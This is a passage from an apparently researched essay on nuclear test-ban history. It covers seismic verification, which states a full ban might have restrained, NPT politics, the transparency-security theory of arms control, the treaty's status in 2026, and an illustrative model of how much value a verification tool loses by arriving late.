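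The American moratorium since 1992 provides some evidence of what happens when a nuclear power stops testing. About sixteen years into it, Robert Monroe, a former head of the Defense Nuclear Agency and an opponent of the full ban, complained that the country had designed and produced no new nuclear weapons. But the Soviet threat had disappeared at almost the same time as the moratorium began, so the lack of tests cannot fully explain this.

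### Why a simple bomb needs no test

Supporters and opponents of a test ban agree that a state could develop a simple fission weapon of perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons without testing it. Its designers can leave room for error by accepting a heavy, inefficient bomb. Lighter designs leave less room, and in a thermonuclear weapon one stage sets off another, so the whole explosion can fail if the first stage releases too little energy. *Nuclear proliferation and testing* (Corden and Hafemeister, 2014) credits a test ban with stopping thermonuclear weapons and warheads small enough for missiles, but not the simplest bombs.

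Even a simple design leaves what Garwin called "a nagging doubt". North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded only about 0.6 kilotons, and Graham and Hafemeister describe it as essentially a failure. Without the test, North Korea might have kept believing the device worked.

Five weeks before the treaty was signed, the CIA judged in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that a country was unlikely to stockpile untested weapons of its own design except in "the most unusual and pressing circumstances". It also noted that testing underground would cost more, take longer and yield less information than testing in the open air. The limited treaty therefore already made testing harder for any newcomer that signed it, and a full ban would have added less than a comparison with unrestricted testing suggests.

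### Which countries a full ban would have stopped

The table gives a judgement for each country.

| Country | First declared test | Effect of a full ban in 1963 | Effect of a full ban in about 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1960 | None, because it would probably have stayed out | None, for the same reason |
| China | 1964 | None, because it would almost certainly have stayed out | None, for the same reason |
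| Israel | None | Little, except on advanced designs | Little, because it already had a bomb |
| India | 1974 | Probably a delay, possibly no test | Possibly a delay, but India was harder to bind |
| South Africa | None | Little | Little |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Some, if India had kept to the ban | Some, if India had kept to the ban |
| North Korea | 2006 | Probably none | Probably none |

France and China are the easiest cases because neither was likely to accept a stricter treaty. Both refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980 (Mistry, 1998, *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). Kennedy had hoped a ban would help keep China from getting the bomb, but China was the only new candidate that the CIA believed had already started a weapons programme. The agency thought China would almost certainly refuse even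 an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and it expected a test ban to meet many of the same difficulties. By 1970 both France and China had also tested thermonuclear weapons.

Israel could have joined a test ban and still built simple nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk, it secretly built a bomb in 1967, and it has never declared a test. The CIA had doubted that Israel would join a pact against spreading the bomb, but Israel did sign a test ban, the CTBT, in 1996, though it has not ratified it. A ban might have kept Israel from trusting more advanced designs, but the CIA thought a country with Israel's limited aims could accept a limited capability.

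South Africa also built a small arsenal without declaring a test, then dismantled its six warheads in 1989. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that some analysts attribute to a secret Israeli or South African test. If they are right, the explosion was in the atmosphere, where the 1963 treaty already banned nuclear tests.

India provides the best evidence that the missing ban did harm. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to all testing in April 1954, and his government supported a test ban throughout the negotiations. The CIA thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme while he was in power. India joined the 1963 treaty, and its first test, in May 1974, was underground and so complied with it. Under a full ban, India would have had to give up the test, break the treaty or openly withdraw.

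That choice might still have led to a test. Nehru died in May 1964, and China exploded its first bomb five months later. A full ban with a withdrawal clause like the one in the 1963 treaty would have let India cite the Chinese bomb as a reason to leave. India could also have stayed in the treaty and built untested weapons, as Israel did. The CIA's estimates implied that India could produce its first device in 1967 or 1968, so India was already holding back for political reasons when it waited until 1974 to test.

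Much would have depended on how the treaty handled explosions for mining and earth-moving. In the 1960s and 1970s, India wanted to ban all nuclear explosions except peaceful ones under international supervision. It called its 1974 test peaceful, but in 1997 a leading Indian nuclear scientist said that the label had come from politicians. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation was willing to propose an exception for peaceful explosions, but warned that it might create a loophole for weapons development. If a full ban had included a loose exception, India could still have conducted the same test.

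India's test also led other governments to tighten controls on nuclear exports. According to Asterisk, suppliers agreed in 1974 on a list of items that required international safeguards and began to coordinate their export rules. These controls made it harder for later states to build a bomb. A ban that prevented India's test could have delayed them, which would have offset some of the ban's benefit.

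Pakistan stayed outside the NPT and tested in May 1998, after India had tested again earlier that month. Graham and Hafemeister expected Pakistan to follow if India ratified the CTBT. If a ban had stopped India from testing, Pakistan might therefore have had less reason to test, although it could still have built simple weapons. Shalikashvili similarly argued that signing the treaty would let both countries keep their nuclear options but could slow an arms race between them.

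North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it belonged to the NPT, and later left the treaty. A government that broke a promise not to make nuclear weapons would probably not have kept a promise not to test them. By 2006 the full ban had been open for signature for ten years, and North Korea had not signed it.

In early 1963 McNamara told Kennedy that eight states might acquire the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India and South Africa followed later, and the other four never did. In Sweden, the CIA expected pressure for a decision on the bomb to grow if progress on a test ban seemed unlikely. The limited treaty still allowed underground tests, but it may have been enough progress to keep that pressure from growing, though the CIA's estimate does not show that a test ban decided the matter.

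### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A full ban might also have restrained countries indirectly, by making the NPT seem fairer. In return for the non-nuclear members' restraint, Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament. Graham and Hafemeister note that a halt to testing, which appears in the preamble, is the only interim disarmament step the treaty mentions explicitly. They call the CTBT and the NPT "inextricably linked", and say non-nuclear states treated a test ban as the main evidence of whether the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain.

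Members reviewed the NPT every five years. According to Graham and Hafemeister, the conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed over the missing test ban, and in 1975 and 1985 the members only hid their disagreement without settling it. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to renew the treaty for a fixed period or make it permanent. Four nuclear powers promised in a letter that April to work for a full ban, and the conference made the NPT permanent and set 1996 as the deadline for finishing the ban.

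As an American ambassador, Thomas Graham visited the capitals of 47 member states between 1993 and 1995 to argue for making the NPT permanent. He and Hafemeister believe that without the promise of a test ban, the members might have renewed the NPT for only 10 to 25 years. Graham was defending his own work and urging the Senate to ratify the CTBT, but the conference documents support the connection he describes.

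India cited the imbalance in the NPT as a reason to reject it. In May 1968 its ambassador Azim Hussein told a United Nations committee that the treaty placed no curbs on the nuclear powers' weapons development, subjected only the other states to inspections, and gave the nuclear powers a special status. A full test ban would have met part of the first objection but neither of the others. Fear of China also gave India a separate reason to stay out.

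By the time negotiators produced a full ban, India had turned against it. Mistry finds that India was enthusiastic in 1994 and expected to join. After the NPT became permanent without a timetable for disarmament, India asked for one in the test ban. On 20 June 1996 it announced that it would not sign. Its objections hardened a week later, when negotiators included India among the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires. In September it said it would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

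Domestic politics also influenced India's policy. The general election of May 1996 encouraged all parties to take a hard line, and it produced a weak coalition that gained support by opposing the treaty. Two years later, a new government carried out nuclear tests and soon said it was prepared to join the ban. India's complaint about disarmament was long-standing, but these changes suggest that it was never the only reason for its policy.

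### Does a test ban restrain anyone?

American critics of the CTBT deny that non-nuclear states' restraint depends on disarmament by the nuclear powers. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, pointed out that Article VI of the NPT requires negotiations in good faith but does not bind states to give up nuclear weapons. Monroe argued that the non-nuclear states benefit most from the NPT because it spares them nuclear-armed neighbours and the expense of an arsenal. On this view, they would keep to the treaty out of self-interest even if the nuclear powers went on testing.

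Some critics go further and argue that testing can prevent proliferation. The United States protects many allies with its own nuclear weapons, which reduces their need to build any. In 2007 a State Department advisory board called this protection the most important reason many allies had given up the idea of building their own. These critics argue that allies might build nuclear weapons if they lost confidence in ageing, untested American warheads. In 1963 the CIA predicted that West Germans would become more interested in a national bomb if they doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

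However, the CIA was worried about whether the United States would be willing to use its weapons, and testing new designs does little to prove that it would. Supporters of the ban add that Japan, South Korea and every NATO member except the United States had ratified the CTBT by 2008. Governments that thought their safety depended on new American tests would have had little reason to support a treaty banning those tests.

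The supporters' claim that the NPT needs a test ban also fits poorly with what happened later. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that other states were unlikely to go without nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race, and it feared a chain reaction that would eventually reach Germany. The arms race continued for another quarter of a century, yet Germany and Japan remained without nuclear weapons. NPT membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and later to nearly every country, mostly while the superpowers were still testing.

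Other causes therefore did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. This fits with *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), a memorandum that treats each government's decision to build nuclear weapons as a separate political and military calculation. A general treaty could influence that calculation, but Rostow thought governments also had to address the specific pressures on each country.

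The missing ban could still have weakened cooperation among states that never wanted the bomb. Margaret Beckett, a former British foreign secretary, did not expect disarmament to change Iranian or North Korean ambitions. She wanted it in order to keep the support of moderate states, whose help was needed to enforce the NPT. Shalikashvili reported that many countries were reluctant to accept stricter inspections while the United States refused to ratify the test ban. This effect seems more plausible than many countries building weapons in protest, but it is harder to measure.

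### How much harm came from the gap

The missing ban most clearly weakened the superpowers' own restraint. A full ban in 1963 would probably have denied them many later warhead designs, although they could have kept their existing thermonuclear weapons and made more. Among the states that acquired weapons after 1963, only India, and through it Pakistan, might have behaved very differently. The lack of a ban also gave India a strong argument against the NPT and caused repeated disputes among the treaty's members.

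Only part of this harm came from the delay in seismology. If monitoring became good enough five to eight years after 1963, and testing continued at 50 explosions a year, about 250 to 400 of the 1,500 underground tests fell within the delay, or between a sixth and a little over a quarter. The rest took place when the technical case for leaving underground tests out of a ban was much weaker.

Only China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons during those years, and a full ban would probably have stopped neither. India first tested in 1974, after monitoring had improved. But negotiators would have had a better chance of binding India to a ban in 1963, when Nehru was alive and China did not yet have the bomb.

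## Was the technology the obstacle, or was it politics?

At least about three quarters of the underground tests after 1963 took place when seismologists could already have monitored a ban on them. Poor instruments cannot explain why those tests stayed legal, and whatever does explain it may already have been a factor in 1963. The technology may have been the obstacle that year, with other obstacles replacing it later. Or governments may have argued about verification when they really disagreed about testing, or inspections may have threatened the inspected side no matter how good the seismology was.

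### Instruments that were not good enough

The technical explanation assumes that American and Soviet leaders both wanted a full ban, that the Americans held back because they could not tell Soviet earthquakes from bombs, and that better instruments would have ended the dispute over inspections. We can check the last assumption using Arthur Dean's formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, enough for 15 unidentified events. In March 1963 American witnesses expected about 75 events a year above magnitude 4.0, so seismologists would have had to identify 60 of them to reduce the required inspections to the three Khrushchev had already offered. The Nevada data of 1971 suggest that the surface-wave comparison could have identified that many.

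By 1963, though, American officials were asking for fewer inspections than the formula called for, so they might not have asked for three if the count of unidentified events had dropped to 15.

### A standard that people choose

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (1999) follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious limits. What she calls the standard American formulation treats verification as the "critical element of arms control", so people who disagree about a treaty tend to argue about how to verify it.

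The people who decide how many missed tests are acceptable also have opinions about testing itself. Someone who wants to keep testing can ask for a higher standard of proof, which is easier to defend in public than openly opposing a ban. When the instruments improve, they can ask about smaller or better-hidden explosions. A supporter of the ban can likewise accept a weak verification system.

On this account, better seismology helps only by persuading people who are undecided about a ban and sincerely worried about cheating. It doesn't persuade people who object to the ban itself.

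### Access that also helps the inspector

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, when arms races are expensive for both sides and inspectors, who cost far less than weapons, could check that neither is cheating. They argue that rivals often can't get as much certainty as they need from inspections, because inspectors see other things as well.

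In their model one state, the host, may secretly try to build a new weapon, and another state monitors it. An attempt costs the host *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is the value the two sides save by having a deal, and *G* is what the host gains from a successful weapon compared with getting caught. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold only if

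[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward for keeping the deal multiplied by the chance of losing it through cheating. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. With invented values of a 10% chance of success, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the right side is 5, and the monitor has to catch at least 44% of unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon's value *G* rises to 75, the monitor has to catch at least 61%.

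Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their opposing security requirement limits how much access the host can safely allow. More access also shows the monitor more that it could use in a war or an arms race, and past some point the monitor would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the host can safely allow only enough access for the monitor to catch half of all attempts, a deal is possible at the lower value of *G* but not at the higher one.

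A country doesn't have to reveal secrets to inspectors if its rival can see enough from outside to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of agreement a closed deal, and one with inspections an open deal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was a closed deal because it needed no inspectors.

There is good evidence that both superpowers saw the trade-off. A 1951 CIA report, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, found that more frequent and thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal made a similar point. Krass (1985), in a study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks both sides were sincere in the 1950s, when Washington wanted controls before promises and Moscow called that espionage. Also in 1959, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty, where inspectors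 would be far from Soviet territory.

The trade-off is more severe with some verification tools than with others. In the early 1980s the United States asked to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such visits at its own plants. In the second round of talks its negotiators proposed permanent access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing technical details of the others. The superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

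*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) extends the theory to new monitoring technology, including satellites, drones and AI. It considers how much a technology improves monitoring from outside, how sure the host can be that it collects only what the two sides agreed, and how much it helps a cheat to hide. Only the first two make agreement easier. Seismology does well on both because distant stations need no permission from the host, and a sealed seismometer inside the country records little apart from ground motion. Decoupling makes agreement harder because it helps a cheat hide a test, so the other side wants more access.

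All three explanations fit 1963, when the instruments were weak, opponents were strong and the Soviet government feared spies. They predict different outcomes for the years that followed.

| Explanation | What should follow once distant monitoring is good | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical inadequacy | A full ban within a few years | Good instruments and willing leaders, but no treaty |
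| Politics of adequacy | Little, until opinion about testing itself changes | Opponents who accept a ban once monitoring meets their standard |
| Transparency and security | A ban without inspections, or with inspections that reveal little else | A host that offers access and a rival that still refuses a ban |

### The limit of 1974

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could by then identify an explosion of about 5 kilotons in Nevada tuff and a smaller one at Semipalatinsk, so the limit was at least 30 times higher than they needed. Even with a generous allowance for muffled tests, the two governments could have set it several times lower. They also gave themselves until the end of March 1976 to finish larger tests.

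The technical explanation does not easily account for the 150-kiloton limit. If monitoring had been the main constraint, the limit should have been near the smallest test that monitors could identify. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits a little better, because the two governments relied on outside monitoring and made a closed deal, as it predicts. But that monitoring would have supported a much stricter closed deal, and the theory does not explain why they set the limit so high. A simpler explanation is that both governments wanted to keep testing most of their weapons.

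### Carter's attempt, 1977–80

Jimmy Carter's presidency is the closest thing to a repeat of the 1963 test-ban negotiations with better detection instruments. According to the Congressional Research Service, Carter sought a full ban instead of pressing for the 150-kiloton treaty to enter into force. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened negotiations in October 1977.

The Soviet side gave up a good deal. It agreed to stop peaceful nuclear explosions while the treaty lasted. It accepted ten sealed seismic stations on its territory, three more than the United States had asked for in March 1963. It also agreed that one party could ask to inspect a suspicious site, though the other could refuse if it gave reasons. The Americans accepted this in place of compulsory visits and a yearly quota, so the two sides no longer had to agree on a number of inspections, which they had argued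 about for fifteen years.

No treaty followed, partly because of strong opposition within the administration, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1978 the directors of the two weapons laboratories told Carter that they could not vouch for the reliability of American warheads without testing them, an objection that better seismic detection could not resolve. His negotiators then proposed a ban lasting only three years. The Soviet side also wanted ten seismic stations on British territory, and Britain, which tested its bombs in Nevada, offered one. Carter gave priority to a treaty on missiles and bombers, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the talks stopped after he lost the 1980 election. Ronald Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume them.

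The failure is strong evidence against the idea that good instruments and willing leaders are enough. It also counts against Coe and Vaynman's argument that hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them. The Soviet Union had offered more access than ever before, and the American laboratories objected on other grounds. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the inspections were still voluntary, so the offer might not have satisfied a determined hawk. That is a fair point, but the opponents of the late 1970s did not say that compulsory inspections would change their minds.

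### The argument over Soviet yields

Reagan also declined to ratify the 150-kiloton treaty as it stood, citing verification problems. In 1984 his administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Some had produced large seismic waves, and the disagreement was over how large a bomb would make waves that large in Soviet rock.

The formula for Semipalatinsk published in 1992 gives a test of exactly 150 kilotons a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at three times the limit. American government analysts did correct for part of the difference between the two sites, and experts argued for years about how much more to correct. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

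The administration said seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and wanted to measure large tests on site. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet teams tried the method at each other's test sites. The two governments agreed on new protocols in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0. It entered into force that December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

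Van Der Vink and Paine think the dispute was a pretext. They write that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw in seismology as a whole. In their view, several administrations used verification to avoid the real question because they wanted to continue testing. Nobody could be sure of the right correction without calibrated explosions at Semipalatinsk, but their case rests more on how officials used this real uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a bomb was 150 or 300 kilotons was not evidence that analysts would fail to detect it.

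The choice of method also fits poorly with the trade-off theory. States that fear for their secrets should prefer the least intrusive method that works. The American government instead insisted on sending people and equipment to the most secret part of a test site, and on receiving Soviet teams in Nevada, even though seismologists were offering to calibrate the distant instruments.

Soviet policy in these years provides the clearest test of whether verification was the obstacle. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and kept the moratorium for eighteen months. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The United States still refused to negotiate a full ban. The Reagan administration said it needed to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for deterrence. It was now giving a reason unrelated to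 verification, as one would expect if politics shaped judgments about whether verification was adequate.

### A treaty in 1996, a defeat in 1999

Seismology improved steadily in the early 1990s, but politics changed much faster. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. The nuclear powers wanted other states to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and a full test ban was part of what those states wanted in return. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2026).

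The negotiators eased the trade-off through the design of the inspections. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, so no member can demand one alone. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, twice the area the Americans wanted in 1963, but the host may shield sensitive installations. The treaty sets no annual quota on inspections. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this treaty well, though it explains the form of the inspections better than it explains why the treaty came in 1996 and not in 1980.

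The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes. Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents argued mainly that small or muffled tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing warheads. Many senators on both sides had asked their leaders to postpone the vote, but relations between Clinton and the Republican majority were very bad after his impeachment, and the two sides could not agree on terms for a delay.

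The state of the technology may explain part of this result. The organisation building the International Monitoring System certified its first stations in 2000, so senators were judging a network that was still largely a plan. An undecided senator could sincerely have wanted to see it work first. But the United States also had its own instruments, and the treaty's prospects in the Senate did not improve as the network grew. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never secured a vote. In 2014 his secretary of state, John Kerry, called the treaty verifiable and its monitoring "one of the great accomplishments of the modern world", Mackby (2014) reports in *The CTBT*. The network is now nearly complete, but the Senate has not voted again.

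No improvement in monitoring can refute the argument that American warheads need testing. The argument about small tests is harder to judge. The tests in dispute shrank from 5–20 kilotons in 1959 to less than one kiloton in 1999. This looks like the rising standard that the politics of adequacy would predict, but it would also happen if everyone argued honestly, because people stop disputing tests of a given size once monitors can reliably detect them. It is more useful to ask whether the smaller tests matter militarily, which weapons experts have long disagreed about.

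Between 1960 and 1963, American officials asked for fewer inspections as the earthquake counts fell, which is what we would expect if they were responding to evidence. But they also extended the proposed ban to tests of every size, which made the treaty harder to check.

### Where the treaty stands in 2026

By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). AP reported that Tonga had joined the month before. The treaty still cannot enter into force until nine particular states ratify it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

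In October 2025 Donald Trump accused other countries of testing and said he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which he meant. Russia and China deny the accusation. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said Russia would resume tests only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

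The following month, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 168 to one, with three abstentions, for a resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). The United States cast the only vote against. Its delegation said that several of the resolution's paragraphs were inconsistent with American policy or under review, and that the country was not currently pursuing ratification.

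By early October 2026, the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi on the 30 September chemical explosion in Nevada.

The best-documented American accusation of secret testing concerns the magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur in 2020. If the Semipalatinsk formula holds there and for such small events, an unmuffled explosion of that magnitude would have had a yield of about five tons of TNT, a thousandth of what the Geneva experts hoped to identify in 1958. A muffled explosion of the same magnitude could have had a much larger yield. No network now planned could rule out every test of this kind, so a government that insists on certainty will have a technical reason to refuse a total ban. Robert Floyd of the CTBTO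 has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify the test ban treaty together, which would address each country's reluctance to go first and require no new instruments.

### Did the instruments miss their moment?

The later failures do not settle what would have happened in 1963. A defender of the technical explanation can accept all of them and say that the chance for a full ban had passed by then. Of the three leaders who had worked for one, Macmillan resigned in October 1963, Kennedy was assassinated in November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him a year later. By the time seismology was good, around 1970, governments had other priorities. On this view, a ban needed instruments and political will at the same time, and in 1963 governments had the will but lacked the instruments.

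The delay may also have weakened the political will for a ban and created some of the opposition Carter met. Underground testing was new in 1963, but by the time he sought a ban, the laboratories had depended on it for fourteen years and had used it to develop a generation of weapons.

This is a good reply, and Carter's failure does not refute it, but it must account for the opposition that already existed in 1963. The Joint Chiefs supported the limited treaty on the condition that underground testing continue, which Kennedy could not have met under a full ban. Better instruments would have weakened the case of senators who feared cheating, but a full ban would still have ended the tests the Chiefs wanted.

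Political opportunities can also recur. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on a closely monitored agreement. The Soviet reforms of the late 1980s fit this pattern, and the yield protocols of 1990 and the full ban of 1996 came soon after. When those opportunities arose, seismologists had working methods and years of joint trials to offer.

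The record after 1970 shows that good monitoring was not enough by itself to produce a ban. It doesn't show that poor monitoring was harmless in 1963, because limited instruments, American opinion and Soviet secrecy all worked against a full ban that year, and their effects are hard to separate. Better instruments would probably have improved the chances of a full ban, though it would still have faced strong opposition in Washington.

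Soviet fear of spying is harder to separate from ordinary bargaining. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow's main worry was military, since access to its territory might help the Americans find targets. Yet Khrushchev had offered up to three inspections. If he could accept three, the added danger from four more, with sensitive installations excluded, seems modest. Soviet archives might show whether his colleagues in Moscow objected to the spying or to the concession, but Coe and Vaynman note that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American ones.

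## How much value does a verification tool lose by being late?

Good seismic detection of underground tests would have been worth more in 1963 than in 1970. By 1970 the superpowers had carried out several hundred more of these tests, and the leaders who had worked for a ban were no longer in power. Delay can reduce the value of other verification tools in the same ways.

### Three losses

The most obvious loss is the spread that happens before the tool is ready. A ban signed in 1970 could not have made designers forget what they had learned from the previous seven years of tests. But only spread that an earlier ban would have prevented counts as a loss, which excludes China's bomb because an earlier ban would not have stopped it.

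Governments may also stop wanting the agreement. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These counts may be rough because the analysis came out of a two-day research event. But satellites and seismometers did not get worse after 2000, so the instruments probably don't explain the drop.

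The third loss occurs when the activity changes and becomes harder to check. South Africa is a mild example, because it gave up its weapons and cooperated. Inspectors had to establish that its declarations covered everything it had ever made, which is harder than checking a country that never started a weapons program. Few governments would allow the access that South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Mayhew and colleagues write that the agency received "any time, anywhere" access and used it to reconstruct the country's past nuclear activities.

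### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data. It assumes that

value kept = share of spread still preventable × probability that the window is still open.

Suppose half of the remaining preventable spread happens every *h* years, and the policy window, if still open, has an even chance of closing within the next *w* years. A tool that arrives *L* years late then keeps a fraction 2^(−*L*/*h*) × 2^(−*L*/*w*) of its value.

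A six-year lag is within the range for seismology. If half the remaining preventable spread happens every 20 years, 2^(−6/20), or 81%, is still preventable when a tool with that lag arrives. If half happens every year, only 2^(−6), or 1.6%, is. If the window has a half-life of four years, there is a 35% chance that it is still open. Multiplying that chance by the share still preventable gives the value the tool keeps, which is about 29% when spread is slow and 0.6% when it is fast.

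| Lag | Chance the window is open | Value kept, slow spread | Value kept, fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 81% | 42% |
| 3 years | 59% | 54% | 7% |
| 6 years | 35% | 29% | 0.6% |

When spread is slow, most of the loss comes from the closing window, so it helps to keep governments interested. When spread is fast, the tool would keep only 1.6% of its value after six years, even if the window were certain to stay open. Finishing a year earlier raises the value by about 23% in the slow case and more than doubles it in the fast one.

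The lag is longer if the required standard rises while the instrument is being improved. Suppose an instrument starts six steps short of the standard and improves by two steps a year. It is ready in three years if the standard stays the same, but takes six if the standard rises by one step a year. The extra three years cut the value kept from 54% to 29% in the slow case, and from 7% to 0.6% in the fast one. If the standard rises by two steps a year, the instrument never reaches it.

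The model's most serious omission is the possibility that visible research helps keep a window open. Governments have more reason to keep negotiating if they can see the instruments improving. In 1962 and 1963, new earthquake counts from Project Vela helped the United States reduce the number of inspections it demanded, which kept the talks going. If a research programme doubled the window's half-life from four years to eight, the chance that it would still be open after six years would rise from 35% to 59%. But research can also help close the window. The theory of decoupling gave opponents of a ban one of their best arguments, and a government that wants to delay can ask for another study.

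The formula also assumes that a closed window for agreement never reopens, although negotiators got another chance at a full test ban in the 1990s. It treats a weapon's spread and political will as independent, but a new weapon can create a lobby that defends it or frighten governments into an agreement. It also counts only the value a tool has in preventing spread.

### Satellites that were ready before the treaty

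American reconnaissance satellites were in use before there was an arms agreement for them to verify. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran them, dates the first picture from its CORONA satellites to 18 August 1960. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. In May 1972 they signed two agreements, one limiting missile defences and the other long-range missile launchers, and relied on national technical means to verify both.

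By then analysts had years of practice. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. Analysts were confident because they expected CORONA to have photographed any that existed. The treaty on missile defences also protected the satellites, because each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

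The satellites were ready because the United States had built them to spy on Soviet forces, which it would have done without any treaty. An officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote in 1972 that intelligence collection would concentrate on threats to the country "whether covered by treaty or not". The talks then helped keep the satellites funded. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, the planned successor to CORONA, to save money. CIA officials showed that the American proposals for SALT relied on photographs from HEXAGON, and Nixon reversed the decision.

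The satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. Both sides were developing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA science official, told a Senate subcommittee that national means could verify a ban on testing MIRVs but not a ban on deploying them. Either side could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) describes how this limit became a common basis for arguing that a ban was no longer possible once both sides had finished their tests. The satellite programme had been early for missiles, but it was about to be too late for warheads, because the United States deployed its first MIRVs in mid-1970.

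Verification may not have been what prevented a ban on MIRVs while one was still easy to check. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office warned in 1969 that he could not write a precise, verifiable ban on testing them. American satellites dropped their film in several re-entry capsules, and outside observers could not reliably tell these from warheads. But Allen's office also wanted to protect its satellites from any such ban. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the analyst Michael Krepon argues that monitors could have checked a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections, as an official advisory committee told Nixon at the time. He calls verification concerns "hardly decisive" and thinks both governments wanted the freedom to build the weapons.

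The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, blamed the Americans. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes him recalling that the United States had MIRVs ready by 1970, while the Soviet Union had not begun testing them. He said the Nixon administration attached on-site inspections to its proposed ban because it knew Moscow would refuse. Dobrynin had an interest in defending his government, but his account agrees with Krepon's.

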